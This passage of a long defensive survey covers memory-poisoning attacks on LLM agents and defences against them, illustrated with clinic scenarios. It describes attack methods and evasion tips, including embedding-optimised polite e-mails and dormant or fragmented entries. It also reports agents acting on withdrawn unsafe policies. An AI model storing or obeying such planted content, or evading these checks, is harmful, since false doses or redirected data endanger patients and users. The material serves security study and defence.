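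The published test results come from the project's own benchmark of 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the program caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Two of the missed attacks contained access tokens slightly longer than the detector was designed to catch, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit. The attacks covered prompt injection, changes to protected fields, leaks of sensitive data and abnormal size, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the program can detect false facts.

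The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because a program that flagged 18% of harmless entries would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of 15.

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the program. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, lets users plug in the program's detector when cleaning a poisoned memory. This shows that other developers find the detector usable but does not measure how well it works. OWASP's *Other Projects* page lists the program as an incubator project, and its roadmap gave the end of 2026 as the target for promotion to the "Lab" stage.

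Attackers can read the program's rules because the code is public. Encoding a password differently can hide it from the detector for sensitive data. Knowing the rules helps attackers less against the check on protected fields, because it depends on which field they try to change, not on the wording. Project leader Vaishnavi Gudur told Help Net Security that the rule-based detectors are "a first layer", and that the project plans tests with attacks designed to get around them.

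### Poisoning through e-mails and calendar entries

GhostWriter, an attack that Torres and colleagues built to test office assistants, uses polite messages. The attacker can send the user e-mails and calendar invitations but has no access to the assistant or its memory. The assistant automatically processes and saves each message, often as a summary or a set of facts, without checking whether it is safe or useful. When the user later makes an ordinary request, such as to send a proposal, the assistant retrieves the planted information.

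The attacker also wants the message to resemble the user's future request. To arrange this, the researchers proposed sorting a public collection of e-mails by topic and choosing the topic closest to the target request. A program scores the attack message p by its average cosine similarity to the texts in that topic:

Score(p, T, E) = (1/|T|) × Σ cos(E(p), E(q_i))

Here T is the set of texts in the topic, q_i is one of them, and E is an embedding model. The program rewrites the message and keeps each version that scores higher, until the score reaches a target. The attacker's embedding model differed from the one the assistants used.

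Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models, and repeated every scenario five times. They loaded each memory with a simulated working week of 32 e-mails and calendar events. As noted earlier, about 98% of the polite messages entered memory and 60% took effect. Assistants using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the planted entry 94% of the time on average.

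The memory system ExpeL was the least vulnerable, with 28% to 63% of attacks taking effect. It stores past action plans as examples, which the researchers think makes a model less likely to treat them as established facts. However, ExpeL followed a standard prompt-injection attack in 92% of cases, while most of the other systems almost never did. A design that protects against false memories may offer little protection against direct commands.

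A clinic's assistant could be vulnerable in the same way. Someone might e-mail it to say that a pharmacy has a new address for prescriptions. If the assistant saves the address, it could send a patient's medication list to a stranger weeks later.

### How AM-Sentry scores a proposed entry

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. At every level, a language model evaluates each proposed entry before the system stores it. The lowest level checks only whether the entry is likely to be useful.

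The middle level asks the model to score four properties from 0 to 1: the entry's origin (o), how far to trust it (r), its type (t) and its future usefulness (u). A program then calculates:

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The program stores the entry if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. The suggested score for type is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The score for origin ranges from 1 for something the user said to 0 for an unknown source.

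A serious weakness of these formulas is that V is always 0 for a fact, even one from an unknown source. Suppose an anonymous e-mail claims that a clinic has tripled its starting dose of a drug, and the model scores this 1 for usefulness and 0 for trustworthiness. U is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the program stores the claim. It would probably store the false pharmacy address too, because V can't exceed 0.1 for contact information. Anything the user says has an origin score of 1, which makes V zero regardless of type, so V would also have been 0 for the false opioid guideline that testers typed into Doctronic.

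The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects an entry outright if the model thinks it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. If the entry passes, the program combines the other six scores:

F = 0.6C + 0.4N

C is the average of two scores, one for sensitivity and one for trust in the source. N is the average of the remaining four scores, which cover contradictions with other memories, instruction-like content, verifiability and the reason for saving the entry. The program rejects anything with F below 0.4. A second language model then checks for signs that the text manipulated the first model's scores. The first model scores whether a claim is verifiable, but no step looks up the claim.

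| Level | Polite attack messages that entered memory |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash, about 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Middle | 70% to 84% with Gemini; as low as 71% with GPT-5.4-mini; little change with DeepSeek |
| Strictest | 15% on average with these three models; 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |

Judging memories by usefulness alone gave little protection. Similarly, A-MAC, an existing filter designed to select useful memories, let through 84% of the attacks on average. The strictest level worked much better, but only with a model that could apply the long checklist. Results in the trust-score trial by Sunil and colleagues also depended heavily on the model.

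AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the agent retrieves them. Combining this screen with the strictest level reduced the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour to below 12% for three of the models and to 20% for Llama. Without a defence, the average across all models was about 60%.

### What the protection cost in usefulness

Torres and colleagues also tested whether the defenses made the assistants worse at recalling events from the simulated week and using them in tasks. Some events had changed during the week, such as a meeting that moved to another day. The main results are for the memory system A-Mem. The researchers scored each answer against a reference answer using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For models other than DeepSeek, the strictest level or the retrieval screen lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04, and DeepSeek's fell only slightly. The share of correct tool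 calls changed little overall.

The cost was higher in some combinations. Llama blocked many legitimate messages, and ExpeL's performance fell as the rules became stricter.

For an office assistant, this seems a reasonable tradeoff for blocking most attacks. The results are harder to apply to a clinic because an average treats all forgotten facts alike. Forgetting a patient's allergy could lower the score by the same amount as forgetting a lunch appointment. Five days is also too short to reveal the loss of a fact that matters a year later.

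The attackers in the study did not know about AM-Sentry or adapt their messages to it. The researchers also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. An attacker who knew that the middle level gives facts a vulnerability score of zero could rewrite an instruction as a fact.

### Recording sources and limiting writers

The other checks depend on a provenance record, although the record does not show whether a claim is true. The record should distinguish the source from the author. In the earlier example of the anonymous leaflet, the leaflet is the source and the agent that summarised it is the author.

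The record must also stay attached to the entry, unlike the FIDES labels that disappeared between sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes another limit. A detector can connect an entry with the agent's next action if the agent retrieves the entry through a logged tool call. The log contains no such call when the surrounding software adds entries to the context automatically, as Doctronic did with its clinical note.

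Write permissions limit the damage that one person or program can do. For example, if only a reviewer could add cases to EHRAgent's shared memory, the questions in a MINJA attack would no longer directly affect other users. But permissions don't help when an attacker tricks a permitted person or program into saving harmful content. The summariser in Unit 42's travel assistant was supposed to write to memory, and it saved the attacker's instructions as part of its normal operation.

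### Requiring confirmation and holding back the agent's output

Asking a person to confirm an entry works best when that person knows the answer, so a patient can check her allergies more reliably than a starting dose. The system should show her the exact statement and its source. Otherwise, her "yes" to a vague question could approve something else, as happens in conditional command insertion.

Clinicians can judge whether a dose is right, but they also approve faulty drafts. Asking them to confirm every minor note would take up time and might encourage them to approve without reading. It would be better to ask them to confirm only entries that could do serious harm if wrong, such as allergies, diagnoses and doses.

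A clinic would need to hold the agent's own answers separately from trusted memory until a database or a person confirmed them, because one saved error can lead to many more. EHRAgent did worse when it saved every answer than when it saved nothing new. Approval by a second language model is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, especially if both models read the same false guideline.

### Checking a new starting dose

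Suppose a patient uploads a letter, and a clinic's intake agent finds a starting dose in it for lisinopril, the blood-pressure drug. The agent proposes this entry. (The patient, the letter and the clinic's dose limits are invented.)

| Field | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Start lisinopril at 50 mg once a day |
| Patient | Record number 20417, born 12 March 1958 |
| Source | Page 2 of a letter that the patient uploaded |
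| Author | Intake agent, from a letter signed by Dr Hale |
| Date | Letter dated 2 June 2026; entry proposed 4 June 2026 |
| Status | Proposed |

An ordinary program, not the language model, then makes three comparisons:

1. It looks up the record number in the patient index, the hospital's authoritative list of patients, and checks that the name and date of birth match the letter and the person using the assistant.
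2. It looks up lisinopril in the formulary, the hospital's list of approved drugs and doses. In this example, the formulary permits a starting dose of 5 or 10 mg.
3. It checks whether a prescriber has signed an order for this dose for this patient.

| Proposed dose | Patient index | Formulary | Signed order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | Match | Permitted | 10 mg | Accept |
| 10 mg | Match | Permitted | None | Hold until a prescriber confirms it |
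| 50 mg | Match | Too high | None | Reject |
| 10 mg | Record number belongs to someone else | Permitted | Not checked | Reject |

The program rejects the 50 mg entry. It also logs the rejected claim and its source so that staff can look for other entries from the same letter. The wording of the letter can't change the limit, because the program only compares values.

In the second row, the formulary can confirm that 10 mg is a permitted dose, but not that anyone prescribed it for this patient. If her doctor had chosen 5 mg, a false entry of 10 mg would still pass the formulary check. The program therefore holds the entry outside the agent's context until someone confirms it.

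The check can also delay a correct entry. If new guidance permits a higher dose but the hospital hasn't updated its formulary, the program will reject the new dose. The person responsible for the formulary should update it first, so that the agent and the hospital's other systems use the same limit. For general rules like this, the agent could save a reference to the formulary entry instead of the dose, and look up the current value each time.

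A language model still has to extract the values from the letter, and it can make mistakes that the formulary check won't catch. If the letter said 5 mg and the model extracted 10 mg, 10 mg would pass the check, but comparing it with a signed order for 5 mg would expose the mistake.

### An invented symptom

A few weeks later, the patient has a valid order for 10 mg and talks to the assistant about her blood pressure. She mentions that her husband has a cough. The summary of the conversation contains the words "dry cough since starting lisinopril".

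The patient index confirms the patient's identity, and the medication list confirms that she takes lisinopril. A drug database would list a dry cough as a side effect of lisinopril, which makes the false statement that she had one look more credible. No database records whether she coughed that week. If the agent stores the symptom as a fact, it may later suggest replacing a drug that suits her.

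The patient herself is the best available source. The system could save the statement as "unconfirmed" and ask her about it, showing her the original sentence from the conversation alongside it. This should catch an accidental error by the summariser. It would not help if she had misunderstood the question, or if someone else were using her account.

### Entries that look harmless when they arrive

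Some attacks get through because no single entry looks dangerous at the time. Gao and colleagues tested this with 1,227 cases at three levels. None concerned health care, but the same structures could appear in a clinic:

- **Level 1: a directly harmful entry.** A note gives a false starting dose.
- **Level 2: harmless-looking fragments that combine.** Three separate notes state that the clinic has two dosing charts, that staff prefer the newer one, and that the newer one is on a certain website. The website belongs to the attacker.
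- **Level 3: an entry that stays dormant until a natural trigger.** A note asks the agent to copy an outside address into every discharge letter. It has no effect until someone asks for such a letter.

The benchmark tested ten language models with three memory designs, and the agent retrieved three entries per question. The table shows the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
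|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Filter for unusual content | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Scanner for injected instructions | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Comparison with trusted entries | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Comparison, filter for unusual content and lower ranking of less trusted sources at retrieval | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

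Comparing new entries with trusted ones was the best single defence against directly harmful entries. It removed 89% of corrupted answers at level 1, but only 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3. Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time checks miss harm that appears only later. Their results support this for the comparison check, but less clearly for the language model judge, which removed 73% of corrupted answers at level 1, 57% at level 2 and 75% at level 3. More level 3 attacks than level 1 attacks succeeded against the judge, mainly because level 3 attacks were more effective even without a defence.

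An attack split into fragments is difficult to detect because the system checks each fragment when it arrives, and can compare it with earlier fragments but not later ones. Splitting the attack also makes it less reliable, because the agent must retrieve the fragments together. Across the write-time defences, in 38.6% of level 2 cases every fragment entered memory but the attack failed because the search did not return the full set. When it did return the full set, the fragments influenced the answer 83.6% of the time.

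The comparison check is the closest measured equivalent to using a system of record, but it compares a new entry only with trusted entries already in memory. It calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here, a is the overlap in wording with a trusted entry, s indicates a mismatch in items such as web domains or e-mail addresses, and u indicates words such as "update" or "replace". The system rejects an entry that scores above 0.58. Gao and colleagues do not list wrong doses among the mismatches. If s ignores doses, an entry with a false dose and no update word can score at most 0.45, so it will always pass. A clinic would need to compare the doses themselves, as in the lisinopril example.

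The percentages may be somewhat high. The benchmark scored answers by comparing their words with the expected answers, and two human annotators checked a sample of 800. The automatic scoring matched their judgements on nearly all clearly correct or clearly corrupted answers, but it counted as corrupted 63 answers that both annotators considered ambiguous. This affects comparisons between defences less, because the same scoring applied to all of them.

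The benchmark doesn't show how often the comparison check would reject a genuine change. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%, but those tests used only background entries, which this check stores without testing. For defences with an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of genuine entries in a separate calibration set. If a clinic got the same result, it would lose 15 of every 100 genuine updates, some of which could be new allergies or lower doses. Holding rejected entries for review would avoid losing genuine updates, but staff would have to check every held entry.

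## Checking stored data when it is read, and undoing damage

An entry can pass every check when the agent saves it and still mislead the agent later. Suppose a prescriber signs an order for 10 mg of lisinopril in June and reduces the dose to 5 mg in September. The stored dose of 10 mg was correct in June but is wrong after the change. Other entries look harmless until a later fragment completes them, and someone with access to the database can change an entry after it has passed the checks.

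A read-time check tests an entry when the agent retrieves it or is about to act on it. At that point, the check can use the question, today's date and the other entries the search returned. But it runs for every question, so even a small delay or expense adds up.

The check must cover everything that enters the context, including the sessions that Memora loads along with harmless facts. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, the planted text was in one of these sessions and not in the search results, so filtering only the search results would have missed it.

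### Ranking by trust and setting expiry dates

Similarity search ranks entries by how closely their wording matches the question. A system can also consider the source, for example by multiplying similarity by a trust score. Suppose an anonymous leaflet scores 0.90 for similarity and 0.3 for trust, and the hospital's formulary scores 0.80 for similarity and 0.9 for trust. The products are 0.27 and 0.72, so the formulary ranks first. This works only if the trust scores are sound. In the trial by Sunil and colleagues, 54 poisoned entries had the highest possible trust score, so ranking by trust would not have moved them down.

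*MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating such scores. It stores the results of checks on past tasks with each memory, and uses those results to rank and merge memories and retire old ones. Across four benchmarks of computer tasks, it beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 comparisons. The gain was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 points on terminal and programming tasks. These figures measure task success, not resistance to attack. Feedback is also slower in a clinic, where it may take months to learn whether a prescription was right.

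Expiry dates help with entries that were once true but may no longer be. After the date passes, the agent must confirm the entry before using it. A blood-pressure reading may be out of date within a day, whereas a penicillin allergy may last for life. An expired allergy entry should stay visible while the system asks someone to confirm it, because removing it could leave a prescriber without a vital warning.

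### Separating patients and users

Separating memory limits which entries a search can return. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises developers to divide memory by user, session, organisation or agent, and to allow access across these boundaries only with explicit permission. In Amazon's own memory service, the storage path for a user's preferences can contain that user's identifier. Access rules outside the model block any path the agent isn't allowed to read, even if the agent constructs the wrong path. Developers can still choose to create shared areas. AWS also recommends alarms for attempts to read across boundaries and for unusually frequent writes by one agent.

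A clinic would need to separate memory by patient as well as by user. A nurse who asks about 30 patients is a single user, so separating by user alone could mix the memories of all 30. Neither kind of separation stops poison in a patient's own memory, just as Unit 42's attack on a travel assistant poisoned the user's own memory, or poison in guidelines that every patient's agent reads.

Consumer assistants can also separate health from other subjects, as the first version of ChatGPT's health feature did. That limited how many conversations a false health memory could affect. The current version by default asks permission before using health information in other conversations. Neither measure tests whether a memory is correct.

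### Comparing retrieved entries

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the reasoning that different memories lead to. Suppose an agent retrieves four past cases about starting metformin. If three lead it to check the patient's kidneys first and the fourth leads straight to a prescription, the fourth stands out even if its wording looks ordinary. The system saves detected failures as lessons in a second memory. The paper presents this as a way to break a cycle in which a wrong result becomes a precedent and makes the next error easier.

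The comparison depends on true entries outnumbering false ones. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard works against attacks that add few entries but fails when an attacker adds many false entries that agree with each other, because the true entry then looks like the exception. An agent that keeps saving copies of its own mistake could produce the same false majority without an attacker.

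*MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, checks metadata as well as content for signs of coordinated attacks. For example, six notes about one drug might each look normal, but it would be suspicious if they all came from three new accounts within an hour. A single planted note would not create such a pattern.

Some forged entries imitate the agent's record of its own work. For example, an entry might state that the agent has already validated a source, so the agent skips the check. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a defence that compares such claims with a log of what the agent did. In a clinic, the defence would accept a note that the agent had checked a kidney test only if the log contained that query. The defence reduced attack success to 0% without false alarms in nine combinations of model and scenario. Without it, the attack worked 98% to 100% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini,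 but only 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable, which is plausible but is based on only a few older models.

### SMSR's certified defence

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, gives a mathematical limit on how often an attack can succeed. A server uses a secret key to compute a signature from each new entry's text, session and time. When the agent retrieves an entry, the system discards it if the signature doesn't match.

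Sharma tested SMSR on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. When an attacker wrote entries directly to the database without the signing key, the signature check cut attack success from 93–100% to 0%. But a valid signature shows only that an entry went through the normal writing process and that nobody has altered it since. Doctronic's chatbot wrote the false OxyContin dose itself, so a signing system would have signed it.

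SMSR's other component deals with false entries that have valid signatures. The system retrieves m entries, then several times draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those k. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

If t entries in the pool are false, the chance that one draw avoids them all is

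p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 entries in the pool, one of them false, and five in each draw, p is 0.75. The chance that the false entry appears in at least three of five draws is then 10.4%. In words, the guarantee is that a single false entry wins the vote at most 10.4% of the time, even if the model believes it whenever it appears. This assumes that the key stays secret, the number of false entries stays within the limit and the judge labels answers correctly.

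| False entries | Entries in the pool | Guaranteed limit on attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Protection depends on a large pool with very few false entries. To keep the limit near 10%, the pool needs about 19 entries for each false one. In a more realistic test, an attacker asked ordinary questions until the agent itself wrote and signed the false claim. With 20 genuine entries in memory, SMSR reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%.

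The proof wrongly assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority to win. The procedure chooses the most common of three labels, so with seven draws, three malicious answers would beat two correct ones and two labelled "neither". Sharma's lower limit of 7.1% for seven draws therefore doesn't cover the procedure as written. With five draws, a malicious label without a majority can at most tie, so the result depends on how the system breaks ties.

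The judge is a bigger problem for a hospital because a clinician's new question doesn't come with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, as each test question did. If a judge could reliably recognise a malicious dose, the system could reject it without holding a vote.

Random draws can also miss a true entry. If only one of 20 entries mentions a patient's penicillin allergy, the chance that at least three of five draws include it is 10.4%. Test accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, but that average doesn't show how often the system missed a fact recorded only once.

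SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Sharma estimates that this costs about $0.001 with the small model used in the tests, and that the wait is about twice as long as normal if the calls run in parallel.

Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let through 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. The model answers once with memory and once without, and the defence uses the answer without memory if the two differ. A-MemGuard itself compares several memories, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it works. The simplified version could also reject a true local rule that the model never learned in training, and the comparison does not report accuracy on ordinary questions.

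### Memory without authority to act

Another approach lets stored memories inform the agent but not authorize its actions. A stored note may give a new address for a pharmacy, but a program outside the model decides whether the agent can send anything there. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) bases this decision on each entry's original source.

| Origin | What the entry can do |
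|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Support an action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform an answer |
| Outside content, or anything derived from it | Appear in an answer with its source, but not support an action by itself |

The label is "non-malleable", meaning that rewording can't raise an entry's authority. If the agent summarises an anonymous leaflet as "patient should avoid lisinopril", or a trusted tool repeats the leaflet, the new text keeps the leaflet's low status. An action based on this entry requires either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. If the address changes after approval, the approval no longer counts.

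The guarantee is that outside content can't cause a consequential action without this confirmation or approval, as long as the system labels every entry's origin correctly and the confirming sources are independent. Louck used a program to check this guarantee in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A further computer check and an argument by hand extend the result towards larger systems.

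Louck compared five approaches on eight language models. In the last column, the attacker hides the entry's origin through a summary, a trusted tool's output or several false entries that agree with each other.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Attack with hidden origin succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking which entry came from which | 0% | 47% |
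| Controls that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

Origin-bound authority still allowed all legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. The check took 1.3 microseconds, while a language model took about two seconds to judge the content. In tests with the memory system Mem0, origin-bound authority reduced the attack success rate from 50% to zero.

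These zeros follow largely from the design, because the main benchmark supplies the correct origin labels and a fixed rule rejects untrusted values. A deployed system must also work out which stored value the agent used. Louck's supporting tests did this partly by matching text, which an attacker could evade. The rule also fails if enough trusted sources are compromised. When two independent sources confirmed a malicious value, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

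For a patient at home, the biggest limitation is that the guarantee covers the agent's actions but not its answers. The system could stop the agent from ordering the wrong tablets but still let it tell her to take the wrong dose of the tablets she already has.

A trusted origin also doesn't make an entry true. Mindgard's tester typed the false opioid guideline into Doctronic, so its recorded origin would be the user, one of the most trusted categories. A trusted hospital database can still contain last month's dose.

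### Reading the record again before acting

Before a consequential action, the agent should read the dose, allergies and identity again from the system of record, even if its memory already contains them. To renew lisinopril, an ordinary program could take these steps:

1. Check the patient's name, date of birth and record number in the patient index.
2. Read the current signed order, including the drug, dose and schedule.
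3. Read the current allergy and medication lists.
4. Compare these values with the exact renewal that the agent proposes, and stop if anything differs.
5. Confirm just before sending the renewal that none of the values has changed.

This check would catch the old 10 mg dose in the opening example because the current order is for 5 mg. It makes the same kind of comparison as the earlier check on a new starting dose, but with today's values. If the database is unavailable, the program should hold the renewal for a person to review instead of using the dose stored in memory.

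The check can't detect an error in the record itself. If an AI scribe has written a false penicillin allergy in the chart and the agent has copied it into memory, the two will match even though both are wrong. Louck's rule for independence treats two sources as one if both get their data from the same place, so the chart and the memory would count as one source here. A pharmacy's dispensing history could provide separate evidence about a dose, and the patient could provide it about an allergy.

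If these sources disagree, the agent should stop and show a clinician each statement with its source and date. It should not assume that either the chart or the patient is right. Once the clinician resolves the disagreement, staff should correct the system of record before removing the error from the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent could read the error again and save a new copy.

### Recovering from a false entry

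Suppose a clinic discovers the false note about metformin and kidney tests after 30 days. Recovery involves five steps:

1. Find the original entry.
2. Withdraw it so that no agent can retrieve it.
3. Find the summaries, other entries and decisions derived from it.
4. Restore a clean memory without losing genuine updates.
5. Notify the affected patients and staff.

Investigators can look for a poisoned entry by working backwards from a bad answer. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that estimates how the answer would change without each stored entry, looks for entries that fit oddly into the structure of memory, and combines the two to rank suspect entries. Removing the suspect entries substantially reduced attack success in tests with MINJA, an attack that also worked on EHRAgent. The method requires someone to notice a harmful answer first.

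Withdrawal of stored data should take effect at once, but investigators should keep a copy where agents can't retrieve it. Investigators may need the original text to find other copies or to explain a treatment decision.

### Withdrawn entries that still guide agents

Many memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid but keep them as a historical record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (September 2026), Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested whether agents still act on such facts. They gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer policy that prohibited it. They used nine language models and nine scenarios, such as deleting backups or exporting personal data. None of the scenarios concerned health care.

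The main results come from Graphiti and from mem0 with its normal filter for expired entries switched off. In both, the old policy was correctly marked invalid, but the search returned it every time and ranked it above the new one. The model received only the text of the policies, without their dates or status.

| Defence | Trials in which the agent chose the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
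| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the chosen action afterwards | 18.1% |
| Removing invalid entries before the model sees them | 0% |

Telling the model to ignore outdated facts helped little because its input didn't show which facts were outdated. The check on the chosen action let many unsafe choices through even though it had the text of the withdrawn policy. With mem0's normal filter on, the agent never chose the unsafe action. A hospital that uses such a system should therefore test its retrieval settings as well as the labels in its database.

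The label may also be missing. When Shen and colleagues entered the change as ordinary text, Graphiti marked the old policy invalid in only four of nine scenarios. Zep marked it in six but didn't show the label to applications, and the other three systems never recorded the withdrawal. A clinic that merely tells its agent about a new metformin rule can't assume that the system has marked the old one invalid.

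Agents could still act on an old policy after it was blocked if an earlier decision based on it had been saved. In one experiment, researchers recorded 356 unsafe decisions as new entries and then blocked the old policy. Later agents still chose the unsafe action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, because the decision itself was a current entry. The rate was 7.5% to 12.8% when Graphiti processed the decisions in its usual way, which kept few of them as current entries.

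A second agent using the same memory was a poor reviewer. After the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it in 96.3% of cases. The rate was still 81.7% when the first agent saved nothing, because both agents could read the old policy. Filtering what every agent read from memory reduced unsafe choices to zero.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that looks for contradictory facts and withholds the older one. It stopped some unsafe actions that the ordinary filter missed, but it also withheld current facts. An early version used the order of the search results to decide which fact was older. In one test, it kept an old policy and removed the new one, raising the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both facts and reports a conflict if it can't tell which is newer.

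### Repairing what the entry produced

Deleting the metformin note leaves its copies in place, along with any decisions based on them. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), proving that a system has completely forgotten an item is an open problem.

In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to repair both an agent's memory and its latest answer. Their system follows recorded links from a false entry to later claims, tool calls and memories. It deletes the entry, isolates unsupported copies and repeats only the affected work needed for a new answer. A conclusion with separate evidence can stay. For example, a plan to test a patient's kidneys could remain if it also rested on a recent laboratory result.

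In 150 test cases about shopping, travel and customer support, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time. The new method kept all the genuine memories and used 41.8% fewer model calls. However, the error returned in 26.6% of cases with the new method and 12.1% with the alternative. A clinic should therefore test the repaired agent with new questions before using it again.

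The system's design may explain some of these returns. It isolates an unsupported copy only if the copy repeats a specific item from the false entry, such as a number, date or status term. A summary containing "no kidney test needed" could stay active if the system didn't recognise any of those words as a specific item. The system also accepts a conclusion if one trusted source supports any part of it, so it could keep a plan with a wrong dose because a trusted source supports the appointment date.

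The method assumes that someone has already found the false entry and that the agent recorded which memories it used. Provenance also did best in a separate recovery test in *memorywire*, where researchers planted 30 bad entries. OWASP Agent Memory Guard's content detectors scored 0.036, close to the score of zero for doing nothing. No automatic method could remove a false instruction from an otherwise genuine entry while keeping the genuine part, so a person would have to separate them.

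Restoring a snapshot from before the metformin note could quickly bring back clean memory, but it would also erase 30 days of genuine updates. Staff could then add the later entries again after checking each one against its source. Any entry that came only from the agent's own output should wait until a person or a database confirms it.

Prescriptions based on an agent's bad advice still stand after its memory is repaired. In the earlier example, the clinic's agent retrieved the note for 300 questions and followed it in 120 of them. Staff may have to review all 300 because the log might show what the agent read, but not whether the note influenced its answer. They should contact patients who started metformin without a kidney test and arrange the test. They should also tell the clinicians and pharmacists involved, so that they can correct their records and stop relying on the old advice.

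### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act covers some of these checks. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It doesn't specifically require a log of every memory read and write, but without one a hospital would struggle to find out which patients a false note had affected. The Act generally requires providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could be too short for an entry that stays dormant for a year.

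Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. An agent that saves its own wrong answers creates such a loop, but it is unclear whether saving memories counts as learning when the model's parameters don't change.

The article also requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate, but it describes poisoning as manipulation of the training data, so a false note in an agent's memory fits the description poorly. Planted notes probably fall under the broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs, but that duty would not cover a summariser's accidental error.

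These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original Act places medical devices in this second group if they need an outside conformity assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. The draft names data poisoning as a threat that manufacturers should consider and recommends monitoring performance after release. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft applies only to software that counts as a medical device.

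US law separately requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after sale, and the FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains what to include in an application. A fix that closes the route into memory, like the one for MemoryTrap, may not remove false entries already stored there. A manufacturer's plan would therefore need to cover cleaning the stored data as well as updating the software.
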